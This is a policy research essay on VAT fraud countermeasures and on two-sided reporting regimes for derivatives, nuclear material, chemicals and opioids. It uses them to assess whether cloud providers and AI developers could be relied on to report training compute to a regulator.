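In some frauds, the goods may not move at all. The Brussels Times' *€20 million VAT fraud linked to wireless earbuds exposed in EU-wide probe* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors suspected a group of using shell companies to simulate cross-border trade in AirPods.

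The European Commission estimates that the EU loses €12 billion to €32 billion a year to missing traders, according to Peeters's *Developments at EU level for the fight against VAT fraud* (2026). The underlying study, WIFO's *VAT Compliance Gap Due to Missing Trader Intra-Community (MTIC) Fraud*, covers 2010 to 2023 and attributes 9% to 24% of the EU's uncollected VAT to this fraud.

WIFO, an Austrian research institute, made its estimate by comparing what one member state recorded as sent with what the other recorded as received, using machine learning to help estimate how much of the difference was fraud. This method may miss importers who report their purchases honestly before they disappear, and researchers disagree about how many do. Van der Hel-van Dijk and Griffioen (2025), in *Intra-Community VAT Fraud*, argue that an older figure of €50 billion to €60 billion, which still circulates,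 is too high and based on flawed methods.

One of the largest recent cases is Operation Hermes. On 7 October 2026, authorities working with the European Public Prosecutor's Office carried out more than 300 searches in eight countries and detained 62 people, according to Mobile News' *62 detained in €410m mobile phone VAT fraud investigation*. Prosecutors allege that two syndicates moved phones and other electronics through chains of companies, some of which vanished without paying VAT while others claimed refunds. Prosecutors estimate the loss at at least €410 million.

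### Ecuador's ghost firms

Unlike a missing trader, which usually sells real goods or services, a ghost firm sells only invoices. Its clients use them to claim purchases that never happened, which lowers both their VAT and their tax on profits.

*Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) studies 811 ghost firms identified by Ecuador's tax authority. The authority looked for firms that reported little or no income even though other firms listed them as large suppliers. It tried to contact the suspects, published the names of those it couldn't find and gave them a chance to prove that they existed. Matching thus helped find the ghosts, but the authority had little hope of collecting tax from them because their registered owners could be shell companies, dead people or victims of identity theft.

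In 2015 about 5% of the firms in the study claimed at least one purchase from an identified ghost. For the average client, these false purchases made up 14% of the value of all its purchases. False purchases by all clients totaled $2.1 billion from 2010 to 2015, which is a minimum because the authority won't have found every ghost.

The clients were mostly well-established businesses. Their median revenue in 2015 was $568,000, compared with $111,000 for other firms. Larger firms were more likely to use ghosts, although the very largest relied on them for a smaller share of their purchases. The clients' owners also tended to be rich. Relative to income, people in the top 1% had almost 36 times as many ghost purchases through their firms as people in the bottom 80%.

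The false invoices also looked different from the same clients' ordinary ones:

- **Timing.** Clients recorded more than twice as many ghost purchases in December as in an average month of the first half of the year. Their other purchases rose by only about 6%. By December a firm knows roughly what profit it has to hide.
- **Round numbers.** Before VAT, 6.5% of ghost purchases were exact multiples of $500, compared with 0.7% of other purchases.
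- **Size.** Ghost purchases clustered just below $5,000 including VAT, with very few above. Ordinary purchases showed no such jump.

Ecuadorian firms must pay bills above $5,000 through the banking system. To issue a larger invoice, a ghost would need a bank account that officials could trace, and its client would have to send real money and trust the ghost to return it. A client that wants $18,000 of false costs can avoid this by buying four invoices of $4,500. The clustering below $5,000 shows that clients knew about the threshold, but it doesn't prove that they split invoices, because some may have wanted only small amounts.

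A tax authority can counter invoice splitting by adding up all the invoices between the same two firms. A client could respond by spreading its purchases across several ghost firms. The typical client in Ecuador used only one, but most hadn't needed more.

In 2016 the tax authority stopped pursuing the ghost firms and instead sent 2,382 notices about corporate income tax to 1,589 of their client companies. Each notice listed the amount of false costs on a past return and gave the company ten working days to correct it. The median amount was about $181,000.

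Only a quarter of the notices led the company to amend its return and cut the relevant costs within 90 days. But those companies increased the tax they declared by $20.6 million, or 81%. That is about ten times what the authority had raised with its earlier notices about undeclared revenue, even though it sent far fewer notices this time.

Companies could offset much less this time. When the earlier notices made them declare more revenue, they added almost as much in costs. Now they cut the disputed types of cost by 98 cents for each dollar in the notice and raised others, such as labour, so total costs fell by 72 cents. They did not systematically reduce their declared revenue. Carrillo and colleagues think this may be because the authority could have checked that revenue against customers' records.

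The study had no randomly chosen control group, but companies rarely made such amendments before the notices went out, and those that received no notice did not begin making them. The study also covers only the first round. If the authority repeated the exercise, ghost firms might more often close and reopen under new names before the authority could identify them.

Writing to the clients worked because they had assets, premises and a business to protect. It also gave them a reason to care whether their suppliers were real, which the invoice alone had not done. A system that only gathers reports collects no tax that a missing trader could steal, but a shell company could still file reports in it to hide who actually has the chips.

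### Where false invoices come from

Some false invoices are based on real sales. A shop that hides a sale to a consumer often also wants to hide its purchase of the goods, which leaves the supplier with an invoice that it can make out to another business.

Suppose the cloth factory sells 100 of cloth to a tailor who wants no record of it. The factory writes the exporter's name on the invoice instead. It pays its 20 of VAT in full, and its books match the exporter's. The exporter, which never saw the cloth, claims a refund of 20. The tailor turns the cloth into clothes, sells them for 160 off the books and saves the 12 of VAT due on the 60 of value it added. Together they have gained 32. Pakistani tax officials call these "flying invoices". Waseem gives the gain from each rupee moved in this way as:

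τ + τ × v

Here τ is the VAT rate and v is the value the retailer adds per rupee of purchases. In the example, that is 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.32.

Invoice mills are ghost firms that buy and sell spare invoices. They buy them from businesses whose real customers don't want them, and sell them to firms that want to overstate their purchases or that bought supplies from unregistered sellers. In Pakistan, nearly 97% of the mills' sales in 2004 went to exporters, who can use a false purchase to get a cash refund.

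Waseem could measure this because Pakistan cut the VAT rate from 15% to zero throughout the supply chains of five export industries, including textiles and leather. At a zero rate, an invoice earns no credit, so firms have little reason to lie. Reported purchases in those industries fell by about a third and reported sales by about a fifth, relative to other industries. The number of invoice mills, which had grown steadily, collapsed.

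Waseem's final version, published in 2023 under the same title, puts evasion in these industries at 31% to 46% of the VAT they should have paid. Inflated refunds account for 11% to 23% of potential revenue, and about two-fifths of those refunds relied on invoice mills. Evasion was worse near the end of the supply chain but was also substantial earlier in the chain, where invoices should have prevented it.

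India's goods and services tax suffers from the same fraud. Shell companies issue invoices for goods that never moved, and their customers claim the credits. If the shell companies file returns, they report these fake sales, so the supplier's and customer's reports can match even though both are false.

### Taking the tax out of the seller's hands

The countermeasures are easiest to compare using the importer who sold phones for 1,000,000 and disappeared.

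| Rule | Importer collects | State collects on the sale | Dealer's credit | State's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAT | 1,200,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Reverse charge | 1,000,000 | 0 | 200,000, against 200,000 it owes on the purchase | 0 |
| Split payment | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Credit only after the supplier files | 1,200,000 | 0 | 200,000 if the importer filed | 200,000 if the importer filed |
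| Credit only after the supplier pays | 1,200,000 | 0 | 0 | 0, but the dealer loses 200,000 |
| Invoice valid only once the state approves it | 1,200,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Under the reverse charge, the dealer rather than the importer owes the VAT on the sale between them. The dealer enters 200,000 as tax due and deducts the same amount. The importer never handles the tax, so it can't steal it. A false invoice also no longer reduces the buyer's VAT, because it creates a debt as large as the credit, though the buyer could still use it to reduce its profit tax.

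EU countries may apply the reverse charge to a list of goods and services that fraudsters favour, including mobile phones, laptops, emission allowances and integrated circuits (the category that covers computer chips).

The reverse charge seems to remove missing traders from the goods it covers, but how much money that saves is much less clear. *Effects of the Reverse Charge Mechanism on VAT Gaps* (Bohne, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier research. One study of German tax returns put fraud before the reform at around 5% of VAT revenue. Another used trade statistics around 54 introductions of the reverse charge and found a reduction in fraud worth only 0.07% to 0.21% of VAT revenue. The two studies measured different things, since trade statistics can only reveal fraud that distorts the record of goods crossing borders, but the gap between their estimates is wide enough to leave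 considerable doubt.

Bohne and colleagues then compared the total VAT gaps of the 27 current EU members from 2000 to 2020, before and after each country adopted the reverse charge. They found no statistically significant change, but most estimates pointed towards smaller gaps. With so few countries, they could easily have missed a real improvement. The clearest reduction came from applying the reverse charge to industrial crops.

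Fraud that moves elsewhere could explain part of this. A study of trade data from 2007 to 2019, which Bohne and colleagues also cite, found that the reverse charge eliminated missing-trader fraud in the country that introduced it but pushed fraud into countries that hadn't. Fraudsters can also switch products. The suspected AirPods scheme and the €153 million fuel fraud described in Eurojust's *Authorities target EUR 153 million VAT fraud scheme* (2026) fit this pattern, because neither earbuds nor motor fuel seems to be on the EU's list, though two cases can't show that the list caused the switch. European prosecutors quoted in VATCalc's *EU VAT fraud accounts for half all €25bn budget losses* also observe that more fragmented, linear schemes are replacing the traditional carousel.

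The reverse charge also concentrates the duty to pay the tax on the shop, much as a retail sales tax does. If it covered the whole cotton chain, a tailor who vanished would cost the state all 80. So far this risk looks smaller than critics feared, at least in Germany, where a study cited by Bohne and colleagues found no increase in evasion on sales to consumers.

The EU's permission for this reverse charge expires on 31 December 2026. According to *The implementation and impact of the VAT reverse charge mechanism* (Monda and Megne, 2026), a study by the think tank CEPS and the consultancy Ecorys for the European Parliament recommended keeping the reverse charge for sectors with a demonstrated risk of fraud, subject to regular review. The study also examined an emergency version, which lets a country apply the reverse charge to any sector hit by sudden, massive fraud. No country has used it,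 and tax authorities may struggle to gather the required evidence fast enough.

Between 2019 and 2022 the EU also offered a general reverse charge on domestic sales above €17,500 per transaction, but no member state used that either. An importer who wanted to keep charging VAT on a €1,000,000 sale could have avoided the reverse charge by splitting the sale into 58 invoices below the threshold.

Under split payment, the seller still owes the tax but can't freely use the money collected for it. The dealer pays 1,000,000 to the importer and 200,000 to the state or into a blocked account. Italy introduced this for sales to public bodies in 2015, and Poland made it compulsory for some high-risk goods in 2019. Like the reverse charge, it makes false VAT credits not worth buying, because a client would have to pay the state 200,000 to deduct 200,000. The state also still collects tax at every stage,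 instead of collecting it all from the shop. Honest sellers lose the use of the money between the sale and their next return. Neither method catches sales that the parties settle in cash and never record.

### Making the buyer's credit depend on the seller

Ecuador withdrew buyers' deductions years after they had claimed them. A tax authority can also refuse the credit from the start. Since 2022, Indian firms have been able to claim credit only for purchases their suppliers have reported. This stops a buyer from inventing an invoice on its own, but the buyer can still use a shell company that reports the false sale.

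Indian law also requires the supplier to have paid the tax, which is a much stronger condition. It would fully protect the state in the phone example, but the loss would fall on a dealer who may have done nothing wrong. Dealers would have good reason to investigate their suppliers, and perhaps to avoid new or small ones.

Pakistan took an approach in between, which had the largest measured effect of any countermeasure here. Its tax authority used software to trace each invoice back through several suppliers and compare it with other records, such as customs and income tax data. Until 2013, the law let officials use the results only against firms that asked for refunds, nearly all of them exporters. For other firms, officials had to conduct a normal audit. From July 2013, the software could reject any firm's credit as soon as the firm filed its return, and the firm then had to show that the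 invoice was genuine.

*Using Computerized Information to Enforce VAT* (Shah, 2023) compares domestic firms with exporters, who had faced these checks all along. Domestic firms' credit claims fell by half, with a drop of about 30% for manufacturers and 70% for other firms. Of the domestic firms that had been active before the change, 13% stopped claiming credits, and three-quarters of those also reported no sales, which suggests that they had existed only to issue invoices. Shah estimates that Pakistan's net VAT revenue rose by at least 10%. Revenue rose by less than claims fell because many of the false credits had only disguised other false transactions. Shah, who works for the country's tax authority, describes the results as preliminary.

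The reform hardly changed what officials knew. The authority had been getting the software's results since 2008, but without a quick way to act on them. Shah notes that Pakistani audits have recovered as little as 2% of the tax they found missing. At that rate, a firm would come out ahead even if the authority caught every false invoice, unless the penalty was at least 49 times the tax:

2% × (1 + 49) × tax evaded = tax evaded

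By rejecting the credit up front, the authority no longer had to recover anything.

*Verifiable Value Added Tax*, by Sint Nicolaas and Jafari, describes a more elaborate proposal that would limit how much credit a firm can hand out. Firms request digital VAT credits from the tax authority, up to a maximum, and pass them to their customers with each sale. Encryption hides the individual invoices, so the authority sees only each firm's balance at the end of the period. An importer with a limit of 50,000 could not give its dealer a credit of 200,000, so it could steal at most 50,000 before it vanished. The authority could also hold back refunds until a firm's direct suppliers had paid. Sint Nicolaas and Jafari accept that firms could still disappear owing tax or lie about their sales to consumers. They don't explain how to set the limit for an honest firm that suddenly grows.

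### Approving and reporting every invoice

Some governments treat an invoice as valid only after the seller has sent it to a state platform. Italy has done this for most domestic invoices since 2019, and China's encrypted invoice codes worked on a similar principle. The state's copy fixes the amount, date and names, so the two firms can't change them later or make up an invoice after the year has ended. But the platform doesn't verify delivery, so a registered ghost firm can get approval for goods that don't exist. A missing trader can also get approval for a real sale and then disappear without paying the VAT, and a shop can avoid the platform by not issuing an invoice.

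Approval is the strictest form of what the EU calls digital reporting, in which firms send the tax authority details of individual transactions, often almost immediately. Baert cites estimates that such rules brought EU countries an extra €19 billion to €28 billion of VAT between 2014 and 2019, or roughly €3 billion to €5 billion a year. By comparison, EU countries now raise more than €1,200 billion a year in VAT. Several countries had no such rules for much of that period, so the gain from applying them everywhere could be larger.

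From July 2030, the EU will require electronic invoices and a report of each transaction for sales between businesses in different member states. Authorities now see these sales mostly as monthly or quarterly totals, and Baert notes that by the time they can see a suspicious jump, the fraudsters have already gone. Under the new rules, they should learn within days, from the foreign wholesaler's report, that a newly registered importer has bought €1,000,000 of phones. The rules won't affect domestic invoice mills, except in countries that extend the reporting to domestic sales.

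The gain will depend on what officials do with the earlier warning. EU countries already identify cross-border fraud fairly well through a shared network called Eurofisc, but VATupdate's *Mind the Gap* (2025), which summarises a Commission report, says national authorities are often too slow to cancel the fraudsters' VAT numbers. An importer that sells phones worth 1 million a day steals 200,000 a day in VAT. The state loses 2 million if officials cancel the importer's VAT number after ten days, and about 18 million if they take three months, however quickly the reports arrived.

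## How has two-sided reporting fared outside taxation?

Outside taxation, two-sided reporting usually produces many mismatches, and the recorded explanations are mostly mundane. Governments require it for derivatives, nuclear material, chemicals that could be used in weapons, and some opioid shipments. These cases resemble AI compute more than VAT does, because filing earns no tax credit.

### Both sides of a derivative

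A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of gas. The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) generally requires an EU company that enters into a derivative to report it by the next business day to a trade repository, a firm that collects these reports for regulators. If the other party is also in the EU, it has to report too.

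The repositories first pair the two reports that describe the same contract, then match them by comparing the details field by field. Early results were poor. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, disclosed a matching rate of 40%, thought to be the first official figure, according to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. ESMA released it only after a freedom of information request, and it was still better than some people in the market had feared.

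Pairing has improved a lot recently. According to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), about 30% of reports on open derivatives had no partner in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 the share had fallen to 10–12%. The repositories hold about 35 million records of open derivatives on an average day, so roughly 4 million still had no partner at the end of 2025. These percentages aren't comparable with the 40% series, because paired reports can still disagree about the details.

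ESMA gives much of the credit to new rules that took effect in 2024. Everyone now reports in the same electronic format, and a global product code identifies derivatives that have no securities number. But at the same time, regulators were following up with firms that reported bad data, and firms were getting used to the new format, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the common codes alone.

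### Shipments of nuclear material and chemicals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. When material moves between two facilities, the IAEA should receive a report of the shipment and another of the receipt, which it compares in a process called transit matching. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) estimates that about 500,000 transfers are reported a year. The agency's software could match about 95% of domestic transfers but only 25% of transfers between countries.

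The IAEA's analysts match by hand any reports that can't be matched automatically (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019, *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*). A failed automatic match therefore doesn't mean that anything is missing, but it takes up staff time that could go to more suspicious cases.

The gap between 95% and 25% probably has a lot to do with who writes the reports. Both facilities in a domestic transfer report through their national authority, which can make them use the same codes and can compare their reports before the IAEA sees them, whereas the two authorities in a foreign transfer write their reports separately. But the IAEA is checking on the national government itself, which could make the domestic reports agree if it wanted to hide material. The 95% therefore partly measures how consistent governments' own records are. Google could presumably achieve a similar rate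 if it filed both its cloud division's report and DeepMind's.

Each year, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare the total amount of each listed chemical they exported to and imported from every other country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compares the exporter's figures with the importer's. Many of these chemicals have ordinary industrial uses. For those in Schedule 3, the least restricted list, the OPCW counts a gap as a discrepancy only if it is larger than 30 tonnes. The limits for Schedule 2 range from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne.

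Even with this tolerance, most declarations disagree. For 2019, countries declared 817 transfers above the thresholds, and 581 of them (71%) showed discrepancies, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). The discrepancies involved 92 countries, and the rates in earlier years were similar. The 2019 rate is close to the 79% of cases in which Ugandan firms' VAT figures differed, although the Ugandan comparison was monthly and between individual firms.

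### Why honest reports disagree

All these systems have trouble with the same facts: what changed hands, how much and when. The table gives examples from the IAEA and OPCW systems and from EU share trading, where ESMA also compares the two sides' reports. The returning ship is a hypothetical case that officials and researchers discussed at a meeting on good reporting practice.

| What differs | EU share trades | Nuclear material | Chemicals |
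|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One party drops the zeros at the start of the trade's code | The receiver gives the batch a new name | A country declares one chemical as another |
| Quantity | Volumes disagree, mostly in two countries | The receiver splits one shipment into several batches | A country declares litres instead of kilograms, or a whole mixture instead of the listed chemical in it |
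| Date or time | The parties' clocks are about an hour apart | A ship turns back after its country has reported the export | A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January |

OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes some simple mistakes in reporting chemical transfers. In some countries "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes, and in others it means one thousand five hundred. An exporting country may also declare a transit country as the destination, and a government may not know about shipments to or from a free-trade zone on its own territory.

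Mismatches caused by different national rules are harder to fix than typing errors, which are easy to correct once found. They return every year even if each country follows its own rules perfectly. The OPCW (2017) found that the most common causes of discrepancies for 2015 were differences in how countries had implemented its decisions.

Reporting thresholds can cause a mismatch even if both countries use the same one. Suppose three companies ship 1.2, 0.7 and 0.7 tonnes of a chemical to one foreign buyer, and both countries require companies to report only totals of at least 1 tonne. The exporting country adds up its companies' reports and declares 1.2 tonnes, while the importing country declares 2.6. The convention applies its threshold to the national total, so the exporting country should have counted all three shipments. A compute threshold that applied separately to each cloud contract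 would create the same gap whenever a developer rented from several providers.

Some fields can't be matched reliably at any threshold. For example, EMIR repositories compare the name of a derivative's underlying index, which firms type in as free text. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026) proposes treating mismatches in this field more leniently. Having firms choose a code from a list would probably have prevented most of these mismatches.

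The IAEA has asked receivers to repeat the batch name the shipper used, so that both reports share an identifier. *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names* reports that this has had mixed success and examines container numbers as another way to link the two reports. Gilligan and colleagues say that receivers must also report the quantity the shipper declared and send any correction afterwards.

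When the receiver copies the shipper's quantity, the two reports are much easier to match, but the match provides very little evidence of how much material arrived. The receiver's correction, if it sends one, provides that information. A compute regulator could safely have a developer copy the contract number from its cloud provider's report, but if the developer also copied the hours, its report would not be an independent check on the provider's figure.

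### What happened to the mismatches

When two reports of a derivative disagree, regulators often can't tell which party is wrong. If the parties are in different countries, two national regulators may have to get involved. In its latest campaign, ESMA had 18 national regulators contact 86 reporting entities about 228 problems with their data, each of which could affect many derivatives. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half for 149 of these problems (65%).

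ESMA thinks the improvement largely reflects this follow-up, but it had no control group, and some firms would have fixed their data anyway. Fines can't have played much of a role, because regulators across the EU imposed just two penalties for breaking the EMIR reporting rules in 2024, including a single fine of €90,000. Most of these errors presumably weren't deliberate, so pointing them out may have been enough, though a letter would have done little to deter a firm that was hiding something.

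The OPCW also writes to the countries concerned. Each country checks its records and picks a cause for the discrepancy from a list on the reply form. If it finds no error, it can choose "not identified", which confirms its original figure. If both countries do this, the discrepancy stays unexplained.

The OPCW can also close a case without explaining the whole gap between two countries' declarations. In an example from its guidance, one country declares exports of 55 tonnes of a chemical and the other declares imports of 20, a gap of 35 tonnes. The exporter then discovers that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The remaining 15-tonne gap is below the 30-tonne limit, so it no longer counts as a discrepancy. The limit saves a lot of work on harmless errors, but it also gives a dishonest country some idea of how much it could leave out.

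The IAEA sends countries lists of unmatched imports every quarter and of other open cases every six months. Gilligan and colleagues warn countries against leaving these cases open for "months, years, or even decades". They recommend a permanent email address in each country for such queries, so that the IAEA doesn't lose its contact when an official changes jobs. The IAEA also uses the matching results in its assessment of each country. Frazar and colleagues suggest scoring how well each pair of reports fits, instead of passing or failing it, so that the scores can help guide inspections. Their prototype used a blockchain, but they accept that ordinary software could produce the scores too.

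### Opioid shipments that nobody needed to match

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had much better records than the OPCW and still failed to act on them in time. Manufacturers and distributors of opioids and some other controlled drugs report their transactions to a DEA database called ARCOS. Each report includes the product's standard drug code, the quantity, the date and the other party's DEA registration number. When a manufacturer sells to a distributor, both report the transaction. Pharmacies don't report to ARCOS, so a delivery to a pharmacy appears only in the distributor's report.

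*The Washington Post* obtained years of these records through the courts. In 2019 it reported that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012, or about 36 a year for every person in the country. In 2016, the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* had used DEA shipping records to show that distributors sent nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people.

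The distributors had reported these shipments, so matching wouldn't have exposed them, but comparing the number of pills with the number of residents would have. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the DEA had responded slowly to the opioid crisis and had not used its data systems effectively. The Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that the agency still did little analysis of the data on its own initiative.

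The distributors had incomplete information too, since each knew its own sales to a pharmacy but not its competitors'. In 2018 Congress required the DEA to share this information with them in anonymised form, including how many distributors supplied a given pharmacy and how many opioids it received in total. Cloud providers would likewise see only their own share of a training run if a developer split it among several of them.

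ARCOS is in some ways an encouraging precedent for compute. Companies reported their sales even though they gained nothing by doing so, and the reports later became evidence against them in court. But they may have been willing to report because the DEA seldom used the figures.

### Europe's move towards a single report

ESMA wants to stop collecting two reports of many derivatives, just as EMIR data is getting better. In its final report of July 2026, ESMA lists two-sided reporting among the three biggest causes of cost in EU transaction reporting, and for companies outside finance it is the biggest. Investigating why the two reports don't match costs more than filing the second one.

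Firms spend an estimated €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year on reporting under EMIR and two related laws. The range is wide because ESMA extrapolated it from a small survey. The public authorities that answered a separate survey spend about €19 million in total. So firms bear nearly all the cost of producing and reconciling the data, while regulators have limited staff to follow up on it.

ESMA recommends that when a bank or other financial firm trades with a non-financial company, such as an airline, the financial firm report the trade for both. EMIR already requires this for companies with small derivatives positions. The bank would be legally responsible for the report, and the airline would only have to supply details that the bank couldn't be expected to know. The repositories would no longer need to compare two reports for these trades.

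ESMA rejected one-sided reporting for all trades because regulators would lose the independent data they use to find errors and missing reports. Its own proposal seems to have the same problem in the trades it covers, since the bank would report for both sides. The parties would still have to compare their portfolios privately under a separate rule meant to control risk. This might catch a bank's mistake, but it wouldn't catch a false report that suited both parties.

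ESMA hasn't decided who should report trades between two financial firms and may let both keep reporting. EU lawmakers would have to approve the change for banks and their non-financial customers. In the longer term, ESMA plans to merge the three laws' requirements into one system, which could be in place by the second half of 2031, according to Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*. ESMA calls this "report once", which mainly means that a firm would no longer report the same trade under several laws.

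The case for dropping the second report is much weaker for AI compute. About 184,000 parties reported under EMIR in 2025, according to ESMA. Non-financial companies make up around 55% of those required to report under the EU rules but account for less than 10% of trades, so ESMA's proposal would relieve many firms while affecting few trades. The main buyers and sellers of AI compute are a small group of very large companies that could afford to investigate mismatches between their reports. If a regulator let Microsoft or Google report on a developer's behalf, it would lose the independent figure for some of the transactions it most needed to check.

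## Do buyers and sellers of compute have opposed interests in their reports?

Buyers and sellers of compute have opposed interests in the bill, but mostly not in what they report to a regulator. A cloud provider wants to charge for more hours, and a developer wants to pay for fewer. But no payment depends on the figure they send to a regulator, and both may prefer it to be low.

Compute companies already meet one of the three conditions for self-enforcement, because both sides of a sale want a record of it for payment and tax. Another condition is that someone would notice and punish a mismatch. That depends on the government, and the US could currently compare only exporters' filings with the inventories of validated data centres. The remaining question is whether buyers and sellers want the reported figure to err in opposite directions.

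### What each side wants a regulator to see

A chip seller has little reason to care how many chips an official thinks it sold to a data centre in Texas, unless it also exports to China. It then wants a high figure, because its quota for China rises with its US sales. The data centre's owner would probably prefer a low figure if owning a large cluster brought reporting duties, as it would have under the US proposal of 2024. So an exporter to China and its US customers have opposed interests. But if the chips are going to a restricted buyer, both buyer and seller want the report to show fewer chips or a different destination.

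A developer close to a threshold wants to report few cloud hours, and its cloud provider wants to keep it as a customer. A developer far above the threshold gains much less from lying, because a law that applies above 10^26 operations treats a run of 4 × 10^26 the same as one of 5 × 10^26.

The two sides do have opposed interests if the provider also trains its own models. SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), describes training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity at its Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Suppose a data centre can supply 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and the owner uses 4 million for training and rents out 3.2 million. To hide 1 million hours of its own training, the owner could report that it rented out 4.2 million. The tenant would rather appear to have used less, so it has reason to contradict the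 owner. This is probably the closest parallel to VAT in the compute chain. But this check only works if the regulator knows how many chips the owner has, and even then the owner could claim that the million hours went unused.

Some cloud companies also rent capacity from each other. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft gets some of its compute from "neoclouds", smaller firms that buy chips and rent them out, and rents it to its own customers. The neocloud gets paid whoever uses the machines, so it has little reason to refuse if a reseller asks it to report fewer hours. The reseller could then sell the missing hours without reporting them. It could also report the right total but assign one customer's hours to another, much as Pakistani suppliers did with their flying invoices. The neocloud doesn't know the reseller's customers, so it couldn't contradict the false assignment.

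Cloud companies also resell access to developers' models. Their marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic has good reason to check the sales they report, because a marketplace that undercounts them could pay it too little.

| Sale | If the regulator sees a higher figure | If it sees a lower figure | Opposed interests? |
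|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller to US cloud provider | Seller may gain China quota; provider may face more duties | Seller may lose quota; provider avoids duties | Only if the seller exports to China |
| Chip seller to restricted buyer | Both risk penalties | Both avoid them | No |
| Cloud provider to developer near a threshold | Developer faces new duties; provider may lose a customer | Developer avoids duties; provider keeps the customer | No |
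| Cloud provider to a rival developer | Provider seems to have used less itself; developer seems to have used more | The reverse | Yes, if the regulator knows the total |
| Cloud provider to reseller | Provider unaffected; reseller has more hours to account for | Provider unaffected; reseller has hours to sell unreported | No |

### A hidden sale that benefits both sides

In the cotton chain, hiding a sale of 100 saved the farmer 20 but cost the factory a credit of 20, so they had no gain to share. With compute, both parties can gain from a false report. Suppose a training run has gone slightly over a legal threshold, and the developer would save $20 million in compliance costs and delays if the regulator didn't find out. Its cloud provider expects a profit of $50 million from the developer's business. The provider thinks refusing to report a false figure would raise its chance of losing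 that business by 10 percentage points, so agreeing is worth $5 million to it.

| | Hidden cotton sale | Hidden compute, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's gain | 20 | 5 |
| Buyer's gain | −20 | 20 |
| Combined gain | 0 | 25 |

Before penalties, both companies gain, so neither has to pay the other to take part. Taking penalties into account, collusion pays on average if:

combined gain > chance of detection × combined penalty

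If the chance of detection is 5%, penalties would have to exceed $500 million to deter the two companies. A fine of $1 million, the most that New York's RAISE Act allows for a first violation, wouldn't deter them even if they were certain to be caught. A large penalty on the provider alone might not work either, because the developer could compensate the provider with a bigger order, which would look like ordinary business.

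The provider's $5 million depends on how easily the developer can leave. Anthropic can end its main agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Google's agreement runs until July 2033, so an honest report would put future orders at risk but not the existing contract. The SpaceX agreements are much easier to leave, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

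A developer could also take its next contract to a country with weaker rules, which is why Heim and colleagues think their oversight scheme depends on several countries adopting it. But even a provider that didn't fear losing the customer might agree to lie, since the developer could still offer it up to $20 million.

### Bills, taxes and loans

Buyers and sellers do have opposed interests in some records they keep for other purposes. A developer will dispute a bill for hours it didn't get, so an invoice that it has checked and paid is good evidence of what the provider supplied. If a regulator could get the original invoice, the two companies would have to falsify their billing as well as their reports to mislead it.

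Long-term contracts make invoices less informative. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic has to spend at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity: $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. A developer that expects to fall short of its minimum has less reason to check its bill, because a few extra hours may cost it nothing.

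Income tax gives companies an incentive similar to VAT's. The provider has to declare the bill as revenue, and the developer can deduct it from its taxable profit, so the developer would lose a deduction by hiding the whole transaction. The deduction is worth less to a company making a loss, at least until it turns a profit. But the deduction depends only on the amount paid, so the two companies can report the correct payment to the tax office and still misreport the hours to the compute regulator.

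Suppose the 7.2 million hours in the first example cost $2.50 each, or $18 million in total. If both companies report 5 million hours, the $18 million invoice works out to $3.60 an hour. The regulator would have to know the real price to spot the lie, and prices vary a lot. Anthropic said in its amended stock-market filing that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year ones (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

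Lenders have a stronger interest in counting chips. A company that borrows against its chips wants the lender to think it has plenty, and the lender has reason to check because it may have to sell them if the borrower can't pay. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a separate company buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. If a cloud provider told its lender it had 10,000 chips and the regulator it had 7,000, the loan documents would contradict its report. Insurance could work similarly, because an operator that declares too few chips may not be able to claim for all of them after a fire.

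But lenders and insurers need to know that the chips exist and what they are worth, not which model the chips trained. A lender also wouldn't want to expose a borrower if the penalty might stop the borrower from repaying. Sometimes the lender is also a supplier. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for the chips it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

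### Financial accounts as a second report

Listed companies generally want investors to see high sales, even if they would like regulators to see low use. NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026. A supplier that tells investors about a large contract can't easily tell a regulator that the customer used little of the compute, and misleading investors can lead to lawsuits and prosecution. A regulator can therefore learn something by comparing a company's reports to investors with its reports to the regulator.

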